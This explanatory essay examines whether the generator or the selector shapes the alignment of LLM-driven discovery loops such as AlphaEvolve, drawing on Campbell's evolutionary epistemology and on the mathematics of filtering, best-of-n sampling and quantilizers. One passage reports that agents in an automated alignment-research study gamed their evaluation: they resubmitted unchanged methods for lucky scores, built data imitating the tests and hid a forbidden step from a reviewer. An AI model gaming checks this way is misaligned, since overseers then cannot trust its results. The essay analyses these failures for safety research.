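# Where values enter automated discovery systems built on variation and selection

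## What is a loop of variation and selection, and where can values enter it?

An automated discovery system is software that searches for new results, such as programs, proofs or designs, and does most of the searching without a person. Many such systems work by variation and selection. They produce many candidates, test each one, keep those that do best, and make the next candidates from those. Evolutionary algorithms have worked this way for decades, by changing candidates at random. In the newer systems, the changes are proposed by a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text and code that can write both. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes these edits as deliberate because the model reads an existing program, reasons about how it works and suggests a specific change.

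The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of the company's infrastructure and listed safety measures for advanced AI models among its uses. In a July 2026 update to their launch announcement, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) reported that it had become generally available to Google Cloud customers.

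A system's alignment is how closely its results, and its way of reaching them, match what the people responsible for it want. When one piece of software generates the candidates and another selects among them, it is not obvious which one the system's alignment depends on.

### One cycle, step by step

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, divide AlphaEvolve into two main components. A generator, which is an LLM, introduces variation. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each new program and gives it a score. Before a run starts, the user also supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts of it that the system may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, give the cycle that follows in a few lines of pseudo-code:

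1. The controlling program draws a "parent" from a database of earlier programs, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions and any background the user has provided.
3. The LLM answers with an edit: a passage of the parent's code and the text that should replace it.
4. The controlling program applies the edit. The result is a new variant, the general word for one candidate of whatever sort.
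5. The evaluator runs the variant and returns one or more scores.
6. The variant enters the database with its scores, and later cycles can draw on it.

In a mathematical problem, the evaluator can be very simple. If the goal is to find large graphs with some property, the evaluator runs each variant to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a less direct method, in which each variant was a search procedure. The evaluator gave the procedure a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found.

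The last step, retention, keeps more than the top-scoring program. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a similar system for search-engine algorithms, which splits its database into separately evolving "islands" and each island into cells, according to how long a program is and how much it differs from the rest. A new program gets a cell if the cell is empty or if the program scores strictly higher than the occupant. The database keeps weaker programs that are unlike the top scorer because building only on the top scorer would soon bring the search to a standstill.

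*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a much simpler version of the loop. It gives an AI agent the code for training a small language model. The agent edits one file, trains the model for five minutes, and checks a single number that measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the number improves, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night. The human edits a page of instructions to the agent, and neither of them edits the file that contains the evaluation.

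AlphaEvolve cannot alter its evaluation function either, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes in an account of how mathematicians use it. The commercial version divides the work the same way. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the company supplies the LLMs, the database and the part that writes prompts, and the customer is responsible for the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues summarise this division as the human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?".

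An evaluator is one kind of selector, meaning anything that decides which variants a loop keeps. The selector can be a proof checker, a second LLM acting as judge, or a person. In some recent systems, the generator and selector are no longer clearly separate. *AgentDiscover* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, where the LLM only makes proposals within a search procedure that people designed, with systems where a coding agent controls the search. One of these, Meta-Harness, has no selection rule. Its agent reads every earlier attempt with its score and decides what to change next. The tests still produce the scores, but the model that writes the variants also chooses which ones to build on.

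### An example: training a model to lie less

For example, a loop's variants could be methods of training a small language model to lie less. In each cycle, an LLM writes a training method, a program applies it to a fresh copy of the small model, and an honesty test scores the trained copy. The loop keeps the methods that score best and includes them when it prompts the LLM for more.

A model can say something false without lying, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes. They take a plain factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state a falsehood about it. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with extra indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and treat a consistent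 answer as the model's belief. A second LLM translates all the replies into definite values, and a program compares them. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of cases in which the statement under pressure differs from the belief. Cases where the model dodges the question or has no settled belief do not count as lies. The test also leaves out deception by withholding the truth.

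*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a real loop of this kind, in which AI agents tried to fix ten faults in small models, including deception. Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one fault for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on a single processor, and a separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five tests. The evaluator combined the results as a geometric mean, so a method that brought no gain on even one test scored zero overall. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was rejected, whatever its score.

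### Where values can enter

"Values" here means whatever favours some outcomes over others, whether or not anyone intended it. A scoring formula contains values in this sense, and so does an LLM's habit of suggesting one family of methods before another. A researcher's moral convictions count to the extent that they influence what the loop produces.

Values enter before the first cycle, when somebody chooses lying as the fault to work on and a small model to study it in. They also enter after the last cycle, when somebody decides which of the retained methods to publish and how to describe the failures. During the cycles, values can enter through the generator, the selector and the rule for retention.

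The generator's contribution is easiest to see when the proposals change but the scoring stays the same. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematical paper that used AlphaEvolve, describes the user's prompt as defining a "proposal distribution", meaning how likely each possible edit is to come up. Georgiev and colleagues saw a large effect from changing the prompt when they used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets. In a finite plane of *q*² points, a Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. The mathematicians then ran the experiment again with a prompt mentioning that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, which is far more for large *q*. AlphaEvolve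 immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually found sets that left out the full *q*^(3/2).

The preferences that guide a loop can affect which ideas it explores as well as the score it reaches. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same research loop on robot navigation twice, once with a stored profile of a researcher's taste to steer the choice of experiments and once without it. The run without the profile produced the best trained controller, but only the run with it explored ways of adapting a controller after training. With only one pair of runs, chance could account for some of the difference, but the result fits their argument that judgements about research direction are "not derivable from the metric being optimised". In the honesty loop, the LLM's training data would have a similar influence.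 If one training technique appears in a thousand of the papers it was trained on and another appears in three, the LLM will probably try the first one sooner.

Values in the selector are often unintended too. For example, under the rule that a dodged question is not a lie, a small model that evades every awkward question gets a perfect honesty score, so the loop could keep a method that teaches evasion. People disagree about whether evasion is a form of dishonesty, but the formula applies one answer throughout the run. Other preferences are included deliberately. Novikov and colleagues let the user have a separate LLM grade qualities that are hard to write into an evaluation function, such as a program's simplicity.

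Retention rules can favour some variants over others with the same score. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which adapts the autoresearch loop to medical AI, instructs its agent to keep a change that leaves performance equal but makes the code simpler. *RankEvolve*'s cells protect unusual programs. Both rules affect which variants later ones descend from, without changing any scores.

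These entry points are not independent. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain earlier programs and their scores, so after a few cycles the LLM's proposals reflect what the evaluator has rewarded. A trait in the final result may therefore come partly from the LLM and partly from the evaluator.

### The selector claim and its rival

The selector claim is that the alignment of what a loop keeps depends mainly on its selector and little on its generator. The argument for it is that bad proposals do no harm if the loop throws them away. Suppose the LLM suggests nine training methods that make the small model more deceptive and one that makes it more honest. If the test rejects the nine, the loop ends up with the same method it would have got from a flawless generator. Novikov and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they write that automatic evaluation allows AlphaEvolve to "avoid any incorrect suggestions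 from the base LLM".

If the claim is right, nobody needs to understand or trust the LLM. Only the test has to be right, and that may be easier to achieve. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay in favour of automating alignment research, argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including that one. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes an extreme case. AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a proof counts if a proof-checking program accepts it. People review only the specifications, which state what the code must do. The design has to hold even if an agent behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing the check. Philipp acknowledges the remaining risk that "a wrong specification can be frozen." The idea that selection matters most is much older than these systems, and the psychologist Donald Campbell built a general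 theory of knowledge on it.

The rival view is that the generator matters too, in the mild form because a selector can only choose from what it is given. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) and *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) both attribute the correctness of accepted plans to the external critics that check them, while completeness, meaning whether the system can reach every relevant solution, depends on the LLM. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) points out that a generator of random strings might eventually produce the right answer, but its chance on each try is so small that it would be useless. Experience with AlphaEvolve is consistent with this. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap LLM was the most economical way to beat the published record on an easy problem, but that it never reached the most elaborate constructions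 on the harder problem of Nikodym sets.

A defender of the selector claim can accept all of this, because a weak generator makes the loop slow or leaves it without results, and a loop without results has not kept anything misaligned.

The rival view has more force when the selector makes mistakes. If some bad variants pass, the share of kept variants that are bad depends partly on how many bad ones the generator offered. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A minimal viable product for alignment* is hopeful, arguing that fooling the evaluator is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics are looking for flaws. Someone replied by asking what fraction of the ten-page documents that a human evaluator would take for a good alignment proposal really are good. *Automated alignment is harder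 than you think* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to judge, so its products could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

Even when the test is sound, two training methods may both deserve the same honesty score yet differ in some respect that the test does not measure. The selector then has no basis for preferring either, so the generator determines which one appears. The selector claim therefore holds only to the extent that the test measures what people care about.

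### Three things that may or may not be aligned

The selector claim is only about the retained artefact, which is the program, proof or training method that the loop keeps. Even with a very good test, problems can arise in how the loop searches or in any model that people later train on the results.

The argument from discarded proposals is weakest when applied to an agent's conduct. If an agent copies secret test data or damages somebody's computer during a run, rejecting its variant afterwards does not undo what it did. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Others had built training data to imitate the tests, or had hidden a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer. Such a search could still find a method that makes models more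 honest.

Some loops don't train any model on their results. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the weights of its LLM (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, with TTT-Discover, which adapts them to the problem during the search. The purpose of the honesty loop is to train further models. Chen and colleagues went beyond small models and let agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with only about 2,400 examples. A method that makes a small model more honest may do less for a large one, or may also teach it something else, and a high score on the small model cannot rule that out.

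## Why did evolutionary epistemologists credit selection with the growth of knowledge?

Evolutionary epistemology tries to explain knowledge with ideas from the theory of evolution. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell (1916–1996) coined the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* divides the field into two projects. One is about how natural selection produced brains and senses that can gain knowledge. The other is about how ideas and scientific theories change, and it often treats that change as a selection process too. Success in one project does not guarantee success in the other, because a brain that evolved by natural selection need not think by selection, although Campbell believed that it does.

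His best-known statement of the argument is a 1960 paper on creative thought. He reprinted its central passage in his last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*, which the journal *Evolution and Cognition* published in 1997, the year after he died.

### Campbell's argument in three steps

Campbell begins with the gap between a modern physicist and some virus-like ancestor. The physicist knows vastly more about the world, and Campbell assumes that no outside source ever supplied the difference. Living things must have gained it themselves, in stages. His explanation has three steps:

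1. Every real gain in knowledge, and every improvement in how well a system fits its environment, rests on blind variation and selective retention. Something produces variants without foresight of which will succeed, a consistent selection process eliminates the failures, and something preserves the rest.
2. Many processes shorten this search, such as vision or a chemist's rules of thumb. These shortcuts contain knowledge about the environment, and earlier blind variation and selection produced that knowledge.
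3. Each shortcut also has blind variation and selection somewhere in its own workings. Trials inside it take the place of moving about in the world, or of living and dying.

A person crossing an unfamiliar room in the dark learns about it as the first step describes, by walking into a table and turning. With the light on, the same person sees the table and walks around it. Vision is a shortcut, and it works because animals with less reliable eyesight left fewer descendants.

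The third step is harder to accept. Radar illustrates what Campbell meant: a transmitter sends out pulses in every direction, and an aircraft "selects" a few by reflecting them. Some selection theorists treat vision the same way. But in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) concede that there is less agreement about this than about selection in learning or immunity.

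Immunity was one of Campbell's favourite examples. In the theory of Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet, the body produces a great variety of antibodies rather than designing one to fit a toxin. Some happen to disable the toxin, and the body then makes those in bulk. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles*, opens with the observation that when something looked like learning, biologists have repeatedly supposed that the environment instructed the organism, and later found that it selected among variants the organism already had. That record is a reason to take Campbell's idea seriously, though it cannot show that scientists' thinking works the way immunity does.

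### Why variation has to be blind

Campbell argued that people who reach a new result by wise anticipation are relying, fully or partly, on knowledge they already had. Anything really new lies beyond that knowledge, so foresight cannot have led them to it. The explorations that succeeded were therefore "in origin as blind as those which failed", and the difference between them lay in the environment they met.

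Suppose a chemist wants a catalyst and has 10,000 compounds to choose from. She uses what she already knows from her training to rule out all but ten. Finding out which of the ten works would give her new knowledge, and for that she has to test them.

Variation can be blind without being random. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) quotes two senses of "blind" from Campbell's 1960 paper. The trials do not depend on the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial is no more likely than an incorrect one, and no more likely at one point in the series than at another. A search party that covers a field square by square in a fixed order is not moving at random, but its search is blind because the order has nothing to do with where the lost object is. Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", according to *The Blind-Variation and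 Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), but the new word did not catch on.

The argument can look true by definition, since nobody can already know what they have yet to find out. Vecchi, in *Epistemological Prospects of Evolutionary Models of the Growth of Knowledge*, notes that Campbell himself called this an "analytic" truth, one that follows from the meanings of the words. Cziko accepts in *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of his book, that the theory can be stated as a tautology, but he replies that it can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. The claim that selection produced every increase in knowledge has such a form, because one counterexample would disprove it.

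The part that is true by definition shows only that the chemist did not know which of the ten compounds would work. Her choices could be blind in Campbell's sense and still be much better than ten compounds drawn from the shelf at random, as they surely were.

### Selectors inside selectors

Campbell used the term "vicarious selector" for an internal stand-in for the outside world. Vecchi's definition requires that a lower-level selection process produced the selector and that the selector now does some of the selecting that process used to do. One of his examples is the instinct to shut one's eyes when an object approaches fast. Natural selection once worked against slow reactions through injury and death, and the instinct now prevents the injury.

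These selectors form what Campbell called a nested hierarchy. Natural selection gave animals a sense of pain and reward, which then determines which of the behaviors they try become habits. In people, memory and language add further layers. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, once memory holds some knowledge that fits the world, people can reject a new idea by comparing it with that knowledge before trying it out. For example, a physicist can reject a hypothesis that violates the conservation of energy without running an experiment.

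Vecchi quotes Campbell's 1974 warning that a vicarious selector is "only approximately accurate" and that the assumptions built into it may no longer hold if the surroundings have changed. For example, a liking for sweet things would have led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but it now leads people to soft drinks and still feels just as trustworthy.

In 1960 Campbell counted the adapted shape of an organism as knowledge. By his last paper he used the word only for the shortcuts, and he considered vision the most important of these. This brought his usage closer to that of philosophers but did not change the three steps.

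### What selection cannot justify

In his last paper, Campbell explicitly says that evolutionary epistemology credits beliefs that fit the world to "the selection processes which weed out", not to the competence of whatever generates the variants. Of all his statements, this one comes closest to the selector claim.

He made it, however, while explaining why the programme has trouble with science. The evolutionary case for trusting our eyes is that natural selection would have weeded out eyes that regularly deceived their owners. Nobody can argue in the same way that natural selection would not have given us untrustworthy fellow scientists. Many influences decide which claims scientists publish, teach and believe, and Campbell thought that a good number of them have nothing to do with truth or work against it. (He called the influences that act alongside the truth "co-selectors".)

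Campbell noticed that the model of variation, selection and reproduction fitted the Appalachian churches that his grandfather, uncle and cousins belonged to as well as it fitted science. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had illustrated evolutionary epistemology with the way Latin split into the Romance languages. Campbell objected, "In no way is Portuguese adapted to Portugal." He argued that Romanian would serve just as well there, with a dozen or so loan words for gathering cork.

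Variation and selection can therefore continue for centuries without bringing anyone nearer the truth. Campbell's theory gives a reason to trust the surviving beliefs only if the things they are about helped select them. By the same reasoning, the fact that an evaluator in an automated loop rejects most candidates is not by itself a reason to trust the ones it accepts.

### Guided guesses

Critics mostly attacked the word "blind". Thagard (1980), in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology*, called the similarities between biological and scientific development superficial. Genetic mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism, whereas scientists form hypotheses in response to a problem and the data they have seen. Thagard also pointed out that theories, unlike genes, have people trying to improve them. Toulmin had already granted much of this, describing variation and selection in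 science as "coupled" because the factors that determine whether an idea survives also influence which ideas people have.

Stein and Lipton (1989) give the fullest defence of Campbell on this point in *Where Guesses Come From*. They admit that if scientists guessed at random, it would be a miracle that an astronomer's conjectures are usually about astronomy, and they offer a two-part reply.

The first is that there is more blind guessing than anyone sees. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a con man writes to 800 gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. He drops the 400 who received the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After three rounds, 100 people have seen only correct predictions and take him for a prophet. Scientists' failed guesses can also go unseen. The guessing may be unconscious,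 the scientist may forget the ideas that led nowhere, or she may make a lucky hit look reasoned when she writes it up. Someone who saw only the final program from an AlphaEvolve run would likewise see none of the failed attempts.

Stein and Lipton offer this as a possibility, not as an explanation of everything. They say it would be "wild" to suppose that Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by one hidden stroke of luck. So in the second part of their reply, they accept that much variation is guided and ask where the guidance came from. They use the term "heuristic" for anything that restricts which hypotheses a scientist produces. Some heuristics are general, such as the rule that a hypothesis should be testable. Others belong to one field, such as the habit of changing an old theory as little as the data allow. Thomas Kuhn's "exemplars", solved problems that scientists use as models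 for new ones, are also heuristics.

A scientist may use one heuristic to reach a conjecture, and may have used another to find that heuristic, but the chain must start somewhere. Stein and Lipton argue that it starts either with something inborn or with a blind guess that worked and that somebody kept. They compare heuristics to what biologists call preadaptations. Half a wing is useless for flying, so it must first have survived for some other reason, perhaps because it helped to trap insects. Heuristics likewise spread because they were useful for something, though not necessarily for their later use.

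They reject the defense that inborn heuristics are also blind in origin because natural selection produced them. If that defense were allowed, the theory would hold even in a world where every belief was inborn and nobody ever tried out an idea, so it would amount only to the claim that Darwin was right about biology. Campbell's second step counts biological evolution among the sources of shortcuts, so his version is more vulnerable to this objection than theirs.

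Heintz (2018), in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, extends the objection from coupling. New scientific ideas come from people with certain abilities and knowledge, and they succeed among people with much the same abilities and knowledge. For example, Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness there helped it spread. Heintz also challenges the steps separately. He grants that natural selection produced our basic mental abilities, but doubts that learning is a process of blind variation and selection. The third step, he writes, "has received little support from contemporary cognitive psychology".

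### Measuring how blind a guess is

Both sides had argued for decades without saying exactly what would make a guess blind. Simonton's papers propose a measure with three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start;
- *u* is its utility, meaning how useful it eventually proves to be;
- *v* is how far the person knew that utility beforehand.

The "sightedness" of an idea is *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*. It is high only when an idea comes readily to mind, works, and comes from someone who already knew that it would. Simonton defines creativity as *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), so a creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising. The numbers for five cases show how the two measures pull apart:

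| Case | *p* | *u* | *v* | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving an equation with a standard formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A likely idea, half known to work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| An unlikely idea backed by an informed hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| A lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A chance discovery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a whole set of ideas, Simonton averages their scores. His example is James Watson, who had four possible ways of pairing the bases in DNA and knew that one must be right. If Watson was equally likely to try each pairing first, and *v* was about a quarter, the correct one scores 0.25 × 1 × 0.25, or about 0.06. The others score zero, so the average is under 0.02, which means that Watson was choosing almost blindly even with only four options left.

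The measure settles one dispute by making blindness a matter of degree, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind, as in the second row. It cannot settle whether great discoveries need blind variation, because Simonton's definition of creativity includes surprise, and a surprising idea is one whose worth was unknown. He acknowledges that his conclusion follows from the definitions. He also shows that creativity and sightedness remain opposed when *v* is left out of both formulas, but originality is then just the opposite of probability.

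Simonton has a good reason for including *v*. Someone who always calls heads, without knowing that the coin is loaded towards heads, will be right most of the time, but it would be odd to call her sighted. Her ignorance matters if the question is who deserves credit for knowing something.

Her ignorance does not, however, affect what a loop keeps. A generator that often proposes good variants fills the database with them, even if nothing in the generator represents why they are good. The same holds for bad variants that the evaluator misses. The relevant numbers here are *p* and *u*, and one can estimate both by drawing many proposals from an LLM and scoring them. It is much less clear what *v* would mean for an LLM, since Simonton defined it as something in a person's head.

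### Does the second step answer the critics?

Campbell's second step is his answer to guided variation, and Bickhard and Campbell give the most general argument for it. If a process meets a standard that nothing is currently selecting for, they see only two explanations, luck or earlier guidance. The guidance also needs explaining, and it is "itself either entirely fortuitous, or is itself a product of prior selections". Luck cannot account for regular success, so selection must have produced it at some point.

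This is a strong explanation of where good guesses ultimately come from. Thagard's observation that scientists try to improve their theories does not refute it, because trying helps only if one has some idea of what an improvement looks like, and that idea also came from somewhere. Stein and Lipton make the same reply, treating intentions as one more restriction on what people guess. Heintz's doubt about learning is more serious. If people can learn by copying or being taught, without blind trials of their own, the second step has to rest on the trials of whoever made the original discovery. That may be correct, but each appeal to earlier trials makes the link longer and harder to check.

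This step does not answer Toulmin and Heintz on coupling. They say that people's guesses today already lean towards what will succeed. Campbell can explain how the guesses came to lean that way, but in doing so he agrees that they do. Vecchi quotes the philosopher Ron Amundson, who called this an ironic result of selection's success. The more selection has shaped the source of new variants, the less is left for the latest round of selection to explain. This does not trouble Vecchi, because science still contains selection processes, and one can study them without pretending that they closely resemble natural selection. That gives a reason to continue the research programme, but it does not answer Amundson's point.

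The step also does not show whether the earlier selection favoured the right thing. A guess that has survived long selection may work very well for a purpose nobody now has. Stein and Lipton's half-wing survived for reasons unconnected with flight, and Campbell warned that old assumptions can persist after the conditions that made them true have gone.

### A language model as stored selection

By Campbell's standard, an LLM in a discovery loop is not a blind generator. Its first attempt at a sorting program usually works. AlphaEvolve also couples generation to selection by design, since it includes the evaluator's past scores in the prompt. Some blindness remains, because the loop would be unnecessary if the LLM's first edit were always the best one.

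The second step suggests that the LLM's good guesses come from several rounds of selection that took place before the loop began. People wrote the text that the LLM learned from, and editors, reviewers and readers influenced which pieces survived and how often others repeated them. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make it better at predicting that text. Later, developers typically have the model produce answers, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They also try out different versions and release the ones they prefer.

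Only some of this fits Campbell's pattern closely. Scoring a model's own answers and reinforcing the best is a form of variation and selection. Learning to predict text fits less well, because the training method calculates which way to change each weight instead of trying changes blindly. It looks more like the instruction that selection theorists hoped to do without. Campbell could reply that researchers found the method itself by trial and error, and that a standard, the prediction error, still governs the result. Either way, the model's habits depend on criteria that somebody applied before the loop's evaluator ran.

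In the loop that searches for ways to make a small model lie less, the LLM might keep proposing to train the small model on examples of honest answers. That method may be common in published papers because it needs few resources and reviewers accept it. The LLM's training then made common methods more probable, and later rounds of scoring may have favoured proposals that looked sensible to a human judge or ran without errors. Low resource needs, acceptance by reviewers and a sensible appearance have all acted as selectors, and none of them is a measure of honesty. If two methods get the same score on the honesty test, those earlier selectors determine which one the loop finds first.

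This changes what it means to ask whether the generator or the selector matters more. Much of what looks like the generator's contribution comes from other selectors at other times. One could defend the selector claim by counting all of them, so that whatever the LLM contributes is ultimately credited to selection. But Stein and Lipton refused to argue this way about biology. If every influence on the generator counts as selection, the claim can never be wrong, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether to check the LLM or the test.

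Campbell's theory does not support the useful version of the claim, which is about the loop's own selector. He credited the growth of knowledge to a long series of selections, and the evaluator is only the last of them. The person who runs the loop can usually rewrite the evaluator in an afternoon, but the earlier selections are much harder to change, or even to inspect, because they lie in the history of a research field and in a company's training records.

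The boundary can also move during a run. TTT-Discover adjusts its LLM's weights as it searches, so the evaluator's results in one cycle change the generator used in the next. AlphaEvolve's prompts have a similar but weaker effect. In both systems, when the evaluator wrongly accepts a bad variant, similar variants become more likely to appear again.

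## How far can selection correct a poor generator?

An LLM's proposals carry the good and bad results of earlier selection, and the loop's own selector can only choose among those proposals. Short mathematical arguments bound how much the selector can correct, and experiments from 2026 show how much real loops gain from it.

### Filtering out bad variants

Call a variant sound if it does what the people responsible for the loop want. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a pass-or-fail test:

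odds that a kept variant is sound = odds before filtering × (pass rate of sound variants ÷ pass rate of unsound variants)

In the loop that searches for ways to make a small model lie less, suppose that 1% of the training methods the LLM proposes work. The honesty test passes 90% of those and, by mistake, 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 proposals, 90 good methods and 495 bad ones pass, so only about 15% of the methods the loop keeps are good. The test multiplies the odds that a method is good (the ratio of good methods to bad ones) by 90/5 = 18, raising them from 1:99 to 18:99.

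The people running the loop could improve either the LLM or the test:

| Change | Sound before filtering | Pass rate of sound | Pass rate of unsound | Sound among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Better generator | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Better selector | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Better generator with more convincing failures | 20% | 90% | 50% | 31% |

The better generator multiplies the odds by about 25 and the better selector multiplies the same odds by 50, so a team that cannot make one improvement can look for an equivalent gain in the other.

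The last row shows a limit of the formula, which treats the pass rates as fixed. A stronger LLM may write good methods more often, but its bad methods may also look better. If half of the bad ones now pass, most of the gain disappears.

A second honesty test of the same accuracy multiplies the odds again, to 324 to 99, if its errors are fully independent of the first test's. Then 77% of the kept methods are sound. That share stays at 15% if the second test overlooks exactly the same faults as the first.

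If the selector rejects every unsound variant, everything that passes is sound, however bad the generator is. Philipp's design aims for this by having a proof checker decide what counts. In this case, the selector claim is correct about soundness, as long as the specification is right and something eventually passes.

### Finding a rare variant

Selection can find an acceptable variant only if the generator produces one. The chance that it produces at least one in a given number of tries is called coverage. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the coverage of *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

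For *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 1,000, coverage is 9.5%. Reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* tries, or about 30,000 in this case. A better selector does not change these numbers, because it cannot select a good variant until the generator produces one.

How serious this is depends on how long each test takes. At one second per test, a single processor can test 30,000 variants in a little over eight hours. At half an hour per test, roughly the time each training method took in Chen and colleagues' experiments on alignment faults, it would need about 21 months.

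### The limit on best-of-*n* sampling

Most loops rank variants by score instead of passing or failing them. The simplest version is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the generator produces *n* outputs independently and the selector keeps the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that a particular output wins, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. It is

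*F*^*n* − *G*^*n*,

where *F* is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than this output, and *G* is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference *F* − *G* is the output's original probability. Since *F* and *G* are at most 1, *F*^*n* − *G*^*n* cannot be more than *n* times *F* − *G*.

Best-of-*n* sampling therefore makes an output at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single sample from the generator. If the LLM would write a certain program once in a million attempts, picking the best of 1,000 attempts will return that program at most once in a thousand runs, even if the evaluator correctly ranks it above every other program.

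A second limit applies to the whole distribution of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-*n* sampling, it is the average, over the winning outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability. Using natural logarithms, it cannot exceed log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for *n* = 10, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 12.8 for *n* = 1,000,000. Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to a million therefore only about doubles the limit.

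Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which earlier papers had used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The better output is selected with probability 1 − (1/2)^*n*, which is the coverage formula with *p* = 1/2. Selection can at most remove the worse output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the bound keeps growing with *n*. They also show that the selected output beats a fresh draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 90% for *n* = 9 and 99% for *n* = 99.

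### Relying on the generator for safety

The same limit restricts harm. Suppose a flawed evaluator gives its top score to a training method that secretly damages the small model. If the LLM proposes such a method once in 100,000 attempts, the best of 100 attempts will be a damaging method in at most 1 in 1,000 runs. If the LLM proposes one in every 100 attempts, the limit gives no protection, and the loop will select a damaging method in about 63% of runs.

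Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" are a safety proposal based on this idea. She presented them at a 2016 workshop while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work with the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The agent's goal leaves out something its operators care about, and that omission matters more as the agent pursues the goal harder.

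A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of a base distribution, rather than always picking the action with the highest score. The base distribution is one that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a human would take, and actions within the top fraction keep their relative probabilities. Each action is therefore at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 1/*q* times as high. With *q* = 0.1, if a human trader would cause a crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer based on that trader's actions would cause one at most once in 100,000.

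A quantilizer's guarantee holds "no matter how badly you specified the goal", according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *explained simply quantilizers*, but it requires a safe base distribution. The commenter suggests using an LLM before any reinforcement learning, if one trusts it to predict safe behavior correctly. The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices, because a series of slightly risky trades can add up to something that no single trade would have done. With *q* = 0.1, ten choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution.

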